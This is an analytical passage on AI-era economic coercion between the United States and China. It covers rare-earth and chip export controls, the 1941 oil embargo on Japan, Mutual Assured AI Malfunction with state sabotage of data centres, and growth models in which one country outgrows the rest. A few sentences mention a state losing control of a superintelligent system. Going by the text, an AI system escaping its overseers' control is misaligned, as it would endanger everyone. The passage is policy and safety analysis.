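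Even a modest stockpile of magnets could have changed the events of 2025. The spring dispute lasted about two months, from the first rare-earth licences to the June deal, and the autumn one lasted about a month, from China's announcement of export controls to their suspension, so a six-month supply would have covered both. China might have held out longer if it had known about the stocks, but it would also have faced American countermeasures for longer.

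Building up stocks is harder when the likely opponent is also the main supplier. China reviews applications for the seven rare earths case by case, so it can refuse an order that looks larger than the buyer needs. The truce gives the United States its best chance to stockpile the materials whose controls are suspended. This is one reason the two-month extensions suit Beijing better than a permanent settlement.

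New suppliers take years to start producing. The American company MP Materials expected a large new magnet factory to begin starting up in 2028, three years after the Pentagon agreed to back it. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum price for some of its rare earths for ten years, to protect it from cheap Chinese competition. New mines take even longer. The International Energy Agency has estimated an average of more than 16 years from discovery to production.

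Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths for longer than any other country. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010 during a dispute over islands, Japan financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and cut its use of the materials. More than a decade later, it still bought over half its rare earths from China. It plans a trial in February 2027 to mine rare-earth mud from the Pacific seabed, but commercial supply is still a long way off. Japan's experience suggests that a determined country can greatly reduce its exposure in ten years but not eliminate it.

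### Stability or a race to decouple

If each side can badly hurt the other, both may decide to leave things as they are, much as in nuclear deterrence, where neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. In 2025 the United States and China twice came close to a serious supply crisis, and both times they made a deal within weeks or a few months. According to CSIS, Washington stopped issuing export controls that might affect China after Busan. The remote-access rule broke that pattern more than a year later, and China responded mostly with words.

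This stability may depend heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that doesn't cover their successors. The truce also hasn't stopped either government from adding restrictions outside its terms. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Soon afterwards Beijing proposed limits on exports of its own AI technology, listed in China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

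Economic deterrence also weakens with use, because a country that has lost its supply of magnets once will start looking for other suppliers. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, since a missile is just as dangerous after the other side has seen it. When the United States cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software firms, and CSIS finds that the effort continued after Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later. CSIS calls the result an arms race, in which each side adds controls while trying to escape the other's, and proposes that the two governments negotiate rules for when and how to use controls.

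Decoupling can also stall. Kumar argues that steady Chinese pressure gives the affected countries a reason to develop new supplies together, but Beijing can divide them by restoring supplies to only some of them. A carmaker that gets its Chinese magnets back has little reason to pay more for Australian ones. Frequent truces may therefore preserve China's leverage better than a long embargo would.

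Mutual vulnerability probably restrains both governments in the short term, because neither can replace what it needs from the other within months. It is less reliable over several years, since the two sides are unlikely to reduce their dependence at the same pace. If new magnet plants open on schedule, the United States could depend much less on Chinese magnets by about 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind at that point. China would then have lost much of its power to retaliate while still needing foreign chips. If its leaders expect this, they have a reason to use that power sooner.

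## When economic pressure leads to sabotage or war

A government that expects its position to worsen may prefer to fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Political scientists call this the preventive motive. Denial can create this motive, because the target usually knows that the sender is trying to weaken it.

### When force becomes worth its cost

Suppose a government wants an outcome worth 100 to it, such as keeping its independence. Using force would give it a 0.5 chance of that outcome and cost 30. L is its chance of getting the outcome without force. Force is worth using when

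100 × (0.5 − L) > 30

If L is 0.4, the government gains only 10 by using force, which is less than its losses from fighting. If an embargo cuts L to 0.15, it gains 35 and fights. It breaks even when L is 0.2. The embargo leads to war by reducing what the government can expect from peace, even though the government is no more aggressive than before.

An embargo can also weaken the target's armed forces. If the embargo immediately cut the target's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4, using force would gain the government only 25, and it would stay at peace. The danger is greatest when L falls immediately but military strength lasts until stocks run out, because the target then has a limited period in which fighting makes sense.

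Sabotage has a smaller downside than war, so it can become attractive sooner. If a covert operation has a downside of 5 and a 0.3 chance of the good outcome, it is worthwhile at any L below 0.25. The difference between sabotage and war is much larger against a nuclear-armed opponent. If open war had a downside of more than 50, it wouldn't be worthwhile even at an L of zero, but sabotage still might be.

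### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Liberal theorists argue that trade discourages war because both sides would lose by fighting. Realists, who see states as competing for security, reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable and may tempt it to seize what it needs. Copeland (2014), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that either can be right, depending on whether a state expects trade to continue. A state that does has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose access to markets and raw materials has more reason to start a crisis, even while trade is still flowing.

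If Copeland is right, a target's beliefs about future restrictions matter as much as the restrictions already in place. A partial embargo that the target expects to tighten could be more dangerous than a complete one that it expects to end soon. But the theory is hard to test because expectations are hard to observe. A historian who knows that a state went to war can easily find pessimistic remarks in its archives and overlook similar remarks from states that stayed at peace.

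### The 1941 oil embargo on Japan

The best-known case is the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan had invaded China in 1937 and held much of the country by 1941, but couldn't finish the war. In September 1940 it allied with Germany and Italy.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009), a study for the US Army War College, traces how American pressure on Japan grew in stages from July 1939, when Washington gave notice that it was ending the two countries' trade treaty. In July 1940 the United States stopped selling Japan aviation fuel and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. By early 1941 it had also cut off all scrap iron, steel, copper and several other metals, but it went on selling ordinary oil. Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. The only other convenient supplier that could meet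 its needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to occupy the south of French Indochina, which would put their forces within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history by Morton, reports that President Roosevelt offered on 24 July to guarantee Japan access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the colony became neutral. Japanese troops moved in the next day. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps.

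Roosevelt meant to keep selling Japan some oil. He had said since October 1940 that cutting it off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. He wanted the freeze to be a noose he could jerk "now and then". But Japanese buyers now needed an export licence from the State Department and permission from the Treasury to spend their frozen dollars. Officials who wanted a harsher policy, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every application. Roosevelt learned of the refusals after returning from an August meeting with Winston Churchill, and let them continue. Record considers his reasons unclear, but suggests he may have feared that a reversal would look like a retreat.

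The freeze cut off between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. Its oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates, and less in a major war. Japan had 70 per cent of America's naval tonnage in late 1941, but as the American fleet grew, it expected to have 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The freeze had suddenly worsened Japan's prospects without war, and each year it waited would reduce its chances in one.

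Conceding looked little better. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina and abandon its alliance with Germany. Japanese leaders feared that if they agreed, the United States would then ask them to give up Manchuria and even Korea. A paper for their 6 September conference predicted that Washington would "demand more and more concessions". In the concession inequality, V was enormous and q, the chance that conceding would end the pressure, was low.

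The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, still hoped for a settlement. In October he asked his war minister, Hideki Tojo, to give way on keeping troops in China. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo took his place. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina immediately if the United States resumed oil sales and stopped interfering in China. American military leaders favoured a temporary agreement, which would have given them time to strengthen the Philippines. China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested sharply, and Washington never proposed one. On 26 November the Japanese carriers sailed for Hawaii.

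Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war. They hoped to take South-East Asia quickly, fortify the Pacific islands and inflict such heavy losses that the Americans would settle. Acheson had thought no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. He was right about the outcome but failed to predict the attack, because Japan's leaders were comparing war with economic ruin or the loss of their empire rather than with the peace they had enjoyed before.

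### Did the embargo cause the attack or only set its date?

Bruce Russett and Roland Worth, whom Record quotes, argue that the embargo caused the attack. The main evidence against them is the timing. Japan decided to move south more than three weeks before the freeze, and its leaders agreed then that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter them. Three army divisions had started training for the tropics in December 1940, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had his staff planning a raid on Pearl Harbor from January 1941. On the opposing view, Japan was already heading for war, and the embargo only determined when it would start.

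But armed forces plan for many wars they never fight. The Japanese navy did not adopt Yamamoto's plan until mid-October, more than two months into the embargo. Shortly after the freeze, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, was still advising the emperor to drop the German alliance and reach an agreement with the United States. The July decision doesn't rule out economic causes either. American restrictions on metals were already hurting Japan, and its leaders feared that oil would be next. This fits Copeland's theory that the fear of being cut off can be enough to cause war. His *A Tragic Choice* (2011) treats the war as preventive.

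The embargo explains Japan's decision to seize the Dutch oil fields much better than its decision to attack the United States. Japan attacked American forces because its leaders, especially in the navy, believed that the United States would fight for the British and Dutch colonies anyway, and that American bases in the Philippines would threaten Japanese supply lines. They may have been wrong. Record points out that Roosevelt would have struggled to win a vote in Congress for a war over those colonies. In August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote.

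The embargo probably affected whether Japan went to war, as well as when. The risk of war was already serious, but the embargo gave Japan a deadline and weakened the Japanese leaders who wanted to keep negotiating. Record identifies Japan's own aggression as the root cause. Continuing to sell Japan oil would also have done harm, because Japan was using it to fight in China.

China's position today differs from Japan's in 1941 because chips keep working for years, whereas Japan's navy burned its oil and its stocks shrank every month. A chip embargo therefore slows the growth of a country's AI without shutting down what it already has. The naval forecasts are a closer parallel. A government that expects AI to decide future wars could view a widening gap in computing power much as Japan viewed American shipbuilding.

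### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to respond to such a gap with sabotage. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that one state's attempt to build it alone would threaten every other state. That state might become able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, or it might lose control of the system and put everyone in danger.

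Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, in an extreme case, physical attacks on data centres. If every government expects this, none should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after its nuclear equivalent, mutual assured destruction. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

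They also want to make it safer. They recommend that governments:

- make clear in advance how they would escalate
- build large data centres far from cities
- let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services

Two Cold War precedents show that people take the motive for preventive attack seriously, but also that governments can feel it strongly and still hold back. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack took place.

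Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, breaks the argument into three claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and gives each claim a probability:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 per cent)
- If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 per cent)
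- If so, the United States would back down to avoid a world war (60 per cent)

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a deterrent could fail even if most of the reasoning behind it is right.

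Delaney raises several objections to the theory. Even a superintelligent system might be unable to disable every nuclear weapon, in which case China would have less to fear. China might also hold back because it expected fierce retaliation. And AI has no clear red line like a nuclear launch, because a country can add computing power gradually, with no single step that obviously justifies an attack. Delaney answers that an unclear threat can still deter, and that small acts of sabotage could show where the line is.

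Chip controls matter most for another of Delaney's objections, that China would have little reason to attack if it expected to stay close behind the United States, either through its own research or by stealing American models. But a country needs chips to run a stolen model at scale, so controls that leave China short of chips make sabotage more attractive by making it harder to keep up in other ways. Delaney suggests that Russia, which can't otherwise compete in AI, might have even more reason to attack than China.

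### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for such a race undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival government would therefore have good reason to attack before the project was complete.

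Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger: the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself. They think a project on the scale required is unlikely to stay secret. Chip controls make it less likely that the rival will expect to win, because they are meant to prevent that.

They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose, for illustration, that joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 1. If r is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 1 + 3r on average and racing is worth 2 + r. Holding back is the better choice if r is above one half. Inspections could raise r, and a measure that looks like part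 of a race would lower it.

The argument depends on AI producing a sudden jump in military power. If progress is gradual, a rival can keep up and has less reason to attack, but states also have less reason to race. The same chips and models now serve both ordinary customers and AI research, so a superintelligence project seems unlikely to be as easy to distinguish from civilian AI as Katzke and Futerman expect, which would make inspectors' work harder.

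### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. China's claim is much older than the AI industry, so chips would add to an existing dispute.

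China couldn't count on Taiwan's chip factories to produce advanced chips if it captured them, whereas Japan could expect to pump oil from the fields it captured. The factories depend on Dutch machines, foreign materials and engineers who might leave, and their foreign suppliers would almost certainly stop serving them after an invasion.

China could hurt the United States without capturing Taiwan's chip factories, because a blockade or a war could stop most of the supply of new American AI chips. The United States would still be ahead at first, since its data centres would keep the chips they already had, but its computing power would grow much more slowly while Chinese factories kept producing chips. In the earlier example, an attack could raise China's chance of a good outcome even if it destroyed Taiwan's factories.

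Export controls also reduce what China would lose in such a war. When Chinese companies could order their best chips from TSMC, an attack on Taiwan would have cut off their supply. An attack would disrupt less of that supply now that TSMC can't legally make advanced AI chips for Huawei, although smuggled and rented Nvidia chips also come from Taiwan. A war would still put China's foreign trade at risk and could lead to nuclear escalation.

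Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building more chip factories in the United States, which would make a Taiwan crisis less damaging to American AI. War over Taiwan could also make sabotage elsewhere more likely. Delaney points out that attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting.

### Why pressure may prevent force instead

Governments often use economic measures instead of force. A government that feels it must respond to a rival can restrict trade when its only other choices would be to do nothing or to attack. The Western technology embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted more than 40 years without a war between the superpowers. But a government that imposes sanctions may still use force, as the United States did when it struck Iran.

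The state applying economic pressure can also have a preventive motive. If the United States could not restrict China's access to chips and feared that China was about to overtake it in AI, it too might consider sabotage. Chip controls improve the United States' chance of a good outcome without force and worsen China's. Whether they make conflict more or less likely overall depends on which government is closer to the point where force seems the better option.

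The chip controls have been in force since October 2022 and haven't led to war. China has responded mainly with trade measures of its own, and Trump and Xi were still meeting in November 2026. This is encouraging, but four years of peace can't rule out a moderate increase in risk. If the controls had doubled the chance of war from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the chance of four peaceful years would have fallen only from 96 to 92 per cent.

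The chip controls may also have been safe partly because they were weak. They leaked heavily and probably caused a delay of only months. Japan didn't go to war over scrap iron either, but it did after losing most of its oil supply. Tighter chip controls would be a harder test of whether such pressure is safe.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Political leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, attacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence will also do less to prevent an attack as AI becomes more capable.

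### Whether China sees itself as racing

A government that doesn't believe in a race to superintelligence has little reason to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

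China's behaviour partly supports this. Its developers publish many of their best models, which a country seeking a secret lead would be unlikely to allow. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200, although more of those chips would help Chinese laboratories in the short term. Its recent proposal to limit exports of Chinese AI technology is evidence against it, and public evidence can't rule out a secret programme.

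The US Commerce Department announced its November 2026 rule on rented chips as a measure to protect "American Super Intelligence Technology". If Chinese leaders take such language seriously, they may conclude that a race has begun and that the United States intends to win it. But Rendall and colleagues note that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls doesn't look like a consistent attempt to race either.

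### How the leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest (2026) propose in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States could offer this reassurance while still denying other countries chips, because a promise about how it will use AI doesn't require it to sell chips to anyone.

Patell and Guest describe two ways to make such a promise believable. Costly signals are actions that would hurt a government that didn't mean what it said. For example, it could commit publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Foreclosure guarantees go further by making an attack on another country's survival difficult or impossible. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, changing the government's internal procedures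 for using AI, and using hardware that prevents models from having certain abilities.

Both approaches depend on a promise holding after the balance of power has changed. A country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation may care little about damaging its reputation. A rival may also reasonably doubt that the next president will feel bound by the last one's promise. Delaney suggests that models could block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard, but doubts that Washington would want to bind itself so tightly.

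Partial reassurance can prevent a war. China may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If China thinks each of these has an even chance, it puts the danger of all three happening at one in eight. A promise that halves the last chance reduces that danger to one in sixteen. In the example at the start of this section, raising L from 0.15 to just above 0.2 would make force no longer worthwhile.

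## Whether advanced AI removes the dependence that coercion needs

Advanced AI could free a target from the dependence that coercion exploits. A leading country might produce almost everything it needs, or a sanctioned one might use AI to steal or smuggle what it can't buy. The first possibility rests on predictions about AI that nobody has built yet, but some evidence already exists about the second.

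### How one economy could outgrow the rest

The researcher Tom Davidson sets out the first possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, published by Forethought, an organisation that studies advanced AI. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger.

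Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend part of its output on making more workers. They would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so growth would keep accelerating. His equation for this is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where the symbols stand for:

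- Y(t), the country's output after t years
- Y₀, its output at the start
- k, how strongly output feeds back into growth
- t, the number of years

Under this equation, a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.1 and two economies that don't trade with each other start with 0.6 and 0.4 of world output, they initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 15 years the larger one produces 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.0 and the smaller one 0.4 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.0.

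| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 15 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 16 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

Most of the change comes in the last few years, so other countries might see little sign of it for a decade. The equation can't hold for long, because it gives the larger economy infinite output after 16.7 years. The result also depends on growth continuing to accelerate. If AI only raised both countries to the same higher, constant growth rate, their shares would stay at 60 and 40 per cent.

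### What the objections mean for an embargo

The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. An embargo could therefore keep a leader of that size from widening its lead, if almost every other country joined.

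The advantage switches to the leader once it produces more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that point, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. That figure makes sense if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, since a ratio of 1 to 3 would become 8 to 3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so an embargo on the United States that its allies didn't join would come from the smaller bloc.

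Even a country with more than half of world output would lack some essential inputs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson considers a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. In Davidson's example of two economies, the larger would fall from 60 to 20 per cent of the original total and the smaller from 40 to 13 per cent. The larger would still have 60 per cent of the remaining output and would still be growing faster.

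That is why a leader might accept the loss. In the concession inequality, C would be the cost of a temporary setback, while V would be lasting economic dominance. The leader might also avoid the setback. It could use its ability to walk away to negotiate a trade deal that preserved its lead, or reduce its dependence gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. Davidson finds the gradual route especially plausible.

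However, his equation suggests that an embargo could set a leader back for a long time unless growth is already extremely fast. With k at 0.1, a leader that fell from 0.6 to 0.2 would need 45 years to reach an 86 per cent share instead of 15, unless it could rebuild the missing industries faster than the equation implies. With k at 1, it would need four and a half years instead of one and a half.

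The example also assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of output, whereas an embargo is meant to hurt the target more. A leader with 60 per cent of total output stays ahead only if the proportion it keeps is more than two-thirds of the proportion the others keep. If the others keep 90 per cent of their output, the leader has to keep more than 60 per cent of its own. A leader that lost two-thirds of its output would fall to 20 per cent of the original total, against 36 per cent for the others, and they would outgrow it.

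Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious objection. The leader has to invent things, but others can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of any AI service they can buy, and can take apart any robot or chip. The leader's companies would also have good reason to work abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories, but the new robots built there would then be in Germany.

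To keep foreigners from copying its companies' products, the government of the leading AI state would have to stop those companies from making very profitable sales abroad. An embargo on all trade with the leader could stop those sales for it. States imposing sanctions would do better to withhold machines and minerals while continuing to buy AI services and robots, although the leader could then refuse to sell.

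Copying may also be too slow to matter. If the leader were improving its technology many times faster than today, a machine could be obsolete before foreign engineers had worked out how to make it. But those engineers would probably have AI too, even if it was a few months behind. How much that gap would slow them down is one of the largest uncertainties in the argument.

The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. A small member of the leading bloc might therefore fear being left behind next. If it controlled an important input, as the Netherlands does with lithography machines, it could threaten to withhold that input unless the others gave it guarantees. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together despite this fear. Precedent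 is less likely to restrain a single country than an alliance, because a country's government can stop its richer half from breaking away.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to leave authoritarian countries behind. He sets aside military intervention, though a country that expected to be outgrown would have a strong motive to use force to prevent it.

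### Economists who expect slower growth

Most economists doubt that AI will make growth accelerate much, as Davidson acknowledges. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why using weak links, the slow steps in production that hold back all the others. In their account, automation helps because machines improve faster than people. In the tasks they study, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. But once machines do the fast steps, the slow ones take up most of the time and money. If a factory takes 10 months to design and 30 to build, an AI system that designed it instantly would still leave 30 months of work.

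*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model, output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, a critic of the model, predicts at least 30 per cent by then in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), because the critic expects automation to come much earlier.

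The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists whose median forecasts were also modest. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Even in a scenario where, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work faster than people, the median forecast for 2050 was growth of only 3.5 per cent a year, with 7 per cent at the top of the likely range. Some respondents pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

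The economists gave that rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. They might put it higher now, since the survey ended in February 2026, before several of that year's strongest models came out. But their 3.5 per cent growth forecast already assumes rapid progress, so faster AI alone wouldn't be a reason to raise it.

Davidson estimates that for one country to outgrow the world, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Output doubles in 20 years at 3.5 per cent annual growth, in almost six years at 13 per cent, and in a little over two and a half years at 30 per cent. Only the 30 per cent rate, which is the blogger's forecast, comes close to the pace Davidson describes.

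*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will take over the slow steps too. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of those steps.

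Weak links also help coercion, because withholding one irreplaceable input can hold up everything that depends on it. Jones observes that damage to a single link can do great harm, although his examples are hackers attacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. A leading AI power will probably keep needing foreign suppliers for decades if the economists are right about growth, but it might not need them for long if Davidson is right.

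### What AI could replace quickly

AI can shorten the time spent thinking much more than the time spent building, which makes some inputs in the AI supply chain much easier to replace than others.

| Input | What AI could speed up | What would probably stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Writing and testing the code | Matching it to a factory's production process |
| Lithography machines | Designing parts and simulating how they work | Making the parts precisely enough, thousands of times |
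| Refined minerals | Finding substitutes and better refining methods | Opening mines and building refineries |
| Electricity | Planning power plants and managing demand | Building plants and power lines |
| Factories | Designing them and supervising production | Construction, and making the first robots |

Software is probably the weakest long-term chokepoint, because strong AI could speed up much of the work that Chinese software firms took on after the American restrictions of 2025. Lithography is at the other extreme. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. China's difficulty in replacing foreign chipmaking tools fits that pattern, although AI may shorten the process by reducing failed experiments.

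Mines, power plants and factories take years to build even when the technology is familiar. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey cited slow construction of power plants, data centres and robotic factories as a limit on growth. AI might avoid some of these delays by finding ways to use less of a scarce material, but a carmaker would still have to test a magnet that used less of it and find someone to produce the magnet in bulk.

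Robots that build factories and more robots would shorten the time a country needs to replace imports. Davidson estimates that physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) could double in about a year after AGI arrives. A country that made 1 per cent of the magnets it needed would take between six and seven years to supply itself if its capacity doubled every year, and about seven months if it doubled every month. An embargo could still do serious damage over six years, but if capacity doubled every month, a seven-month stockpile might prevent most of the harm.

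Davidson makes a similar calculation for a single company that is first to develop AGI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times to overtake everyone else, and it might have only nine months before a rival caught up. He originally thought this unlikely, because it would require capital to double every month and he estimated that it would double once a year. He later called it more plausible because the company might improve its AI well beyond the first AGI before it started building.

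Countries that supply the slow inputs have an advantage for now. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht says these inputs include manufacturing skill in Germany, Italy and Japan, and the Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese parts of the chip supply chain. He doesn't expect any of these positions to last forever, because equipment can become obsolete and others can find ways round a bottleneck. He thinks the countries that hold them should use the income and influence they bring to prepare for what comes next.

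### Why pressure may work only for a limited time

A sender loses its leverage once the target can replace what the sender withholds. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related problem for an international agreement that governments might one day use to halt dangerous AI development. They would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. Such an agreement would be more cooperative than coercive, but it would rely on the same concentrated chip supply.

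Governments could lose this ability in several ways, which Barnett rates by how hard they would be to undo:

- Almost impossible: more efficient training methods, and the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models
- Difficult: chips or chip factories spreading beyond governments' ability to track them, and methods for training one model across many small data centres
- Reversible: states refusing inspections, AI companies gaining political influence, and governments being unwilling to punish violations

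Most of the political obstacles can be reversed, but several of the technical ones can't, so governments that wait until everyone agrees on the danger could by then be unable to act.

An earlier example assumed that the number of chips needed to build a given system halves every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 after about four years at the slowest of those rates, or just over one year at the fastest.

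A few chips can run a model that needed tens of thousands to train, and other governments have no reliable way to check that a target has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A chip shortage would still limit how many copies the target can run at once. That matters if the target depends on large numbers of AI workers, but much less if it has a model that could help a few people make a biological weapon.

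The sender's own dependence could grow in the meantime. According to Leicht, the limited group that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos 5 model in April 2026 included no foreign companies or governments. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. If other economies come to rely on American models, their governments will be less willing to start a trade conflict with the United States. In the concession inequality, s would fall as well as C.

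Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is, and governments may recognise it only after passing it. The contrast between Libya's and North Korea's nuclear programmes also supports acting early. But the evidence of danger will be weaker at that stage, which makes it harder to persuade other countries to join.

Acting early can also make the leverage run out sooner. American controls have given China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the world's chip supply less concentrated. Barnett wants governments to preserve that concentration by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. He also prefers renting out computing power in large, trackable data centres to selling chips to many small buyers. Both policies suit a long campaign better than a ban on chip sales alone, because they slow the growth of independent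 suppliers and leave the sender with something to withhold later.

### North Korea and the theft from Binance

A sanctioned country doesn't need to outgrow other countries if AI can help it live with the sanctions. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies it. American officials see such thefts as a way for the country to evade sanctions and obtain foreign currency, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

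AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after an interview with a fake company. On 20 October, the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they spent almost four hours moving the money.

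How much AI contributed to the theft is disputed. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) quotes security experts who believe the hackers may have used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) sees no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, though he thinks its speed suggests that the hackers were using AI to improve their methods. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that AI was making hacking much easier, but he has an obvious interest in an explanation that puts less blame on the exchange.

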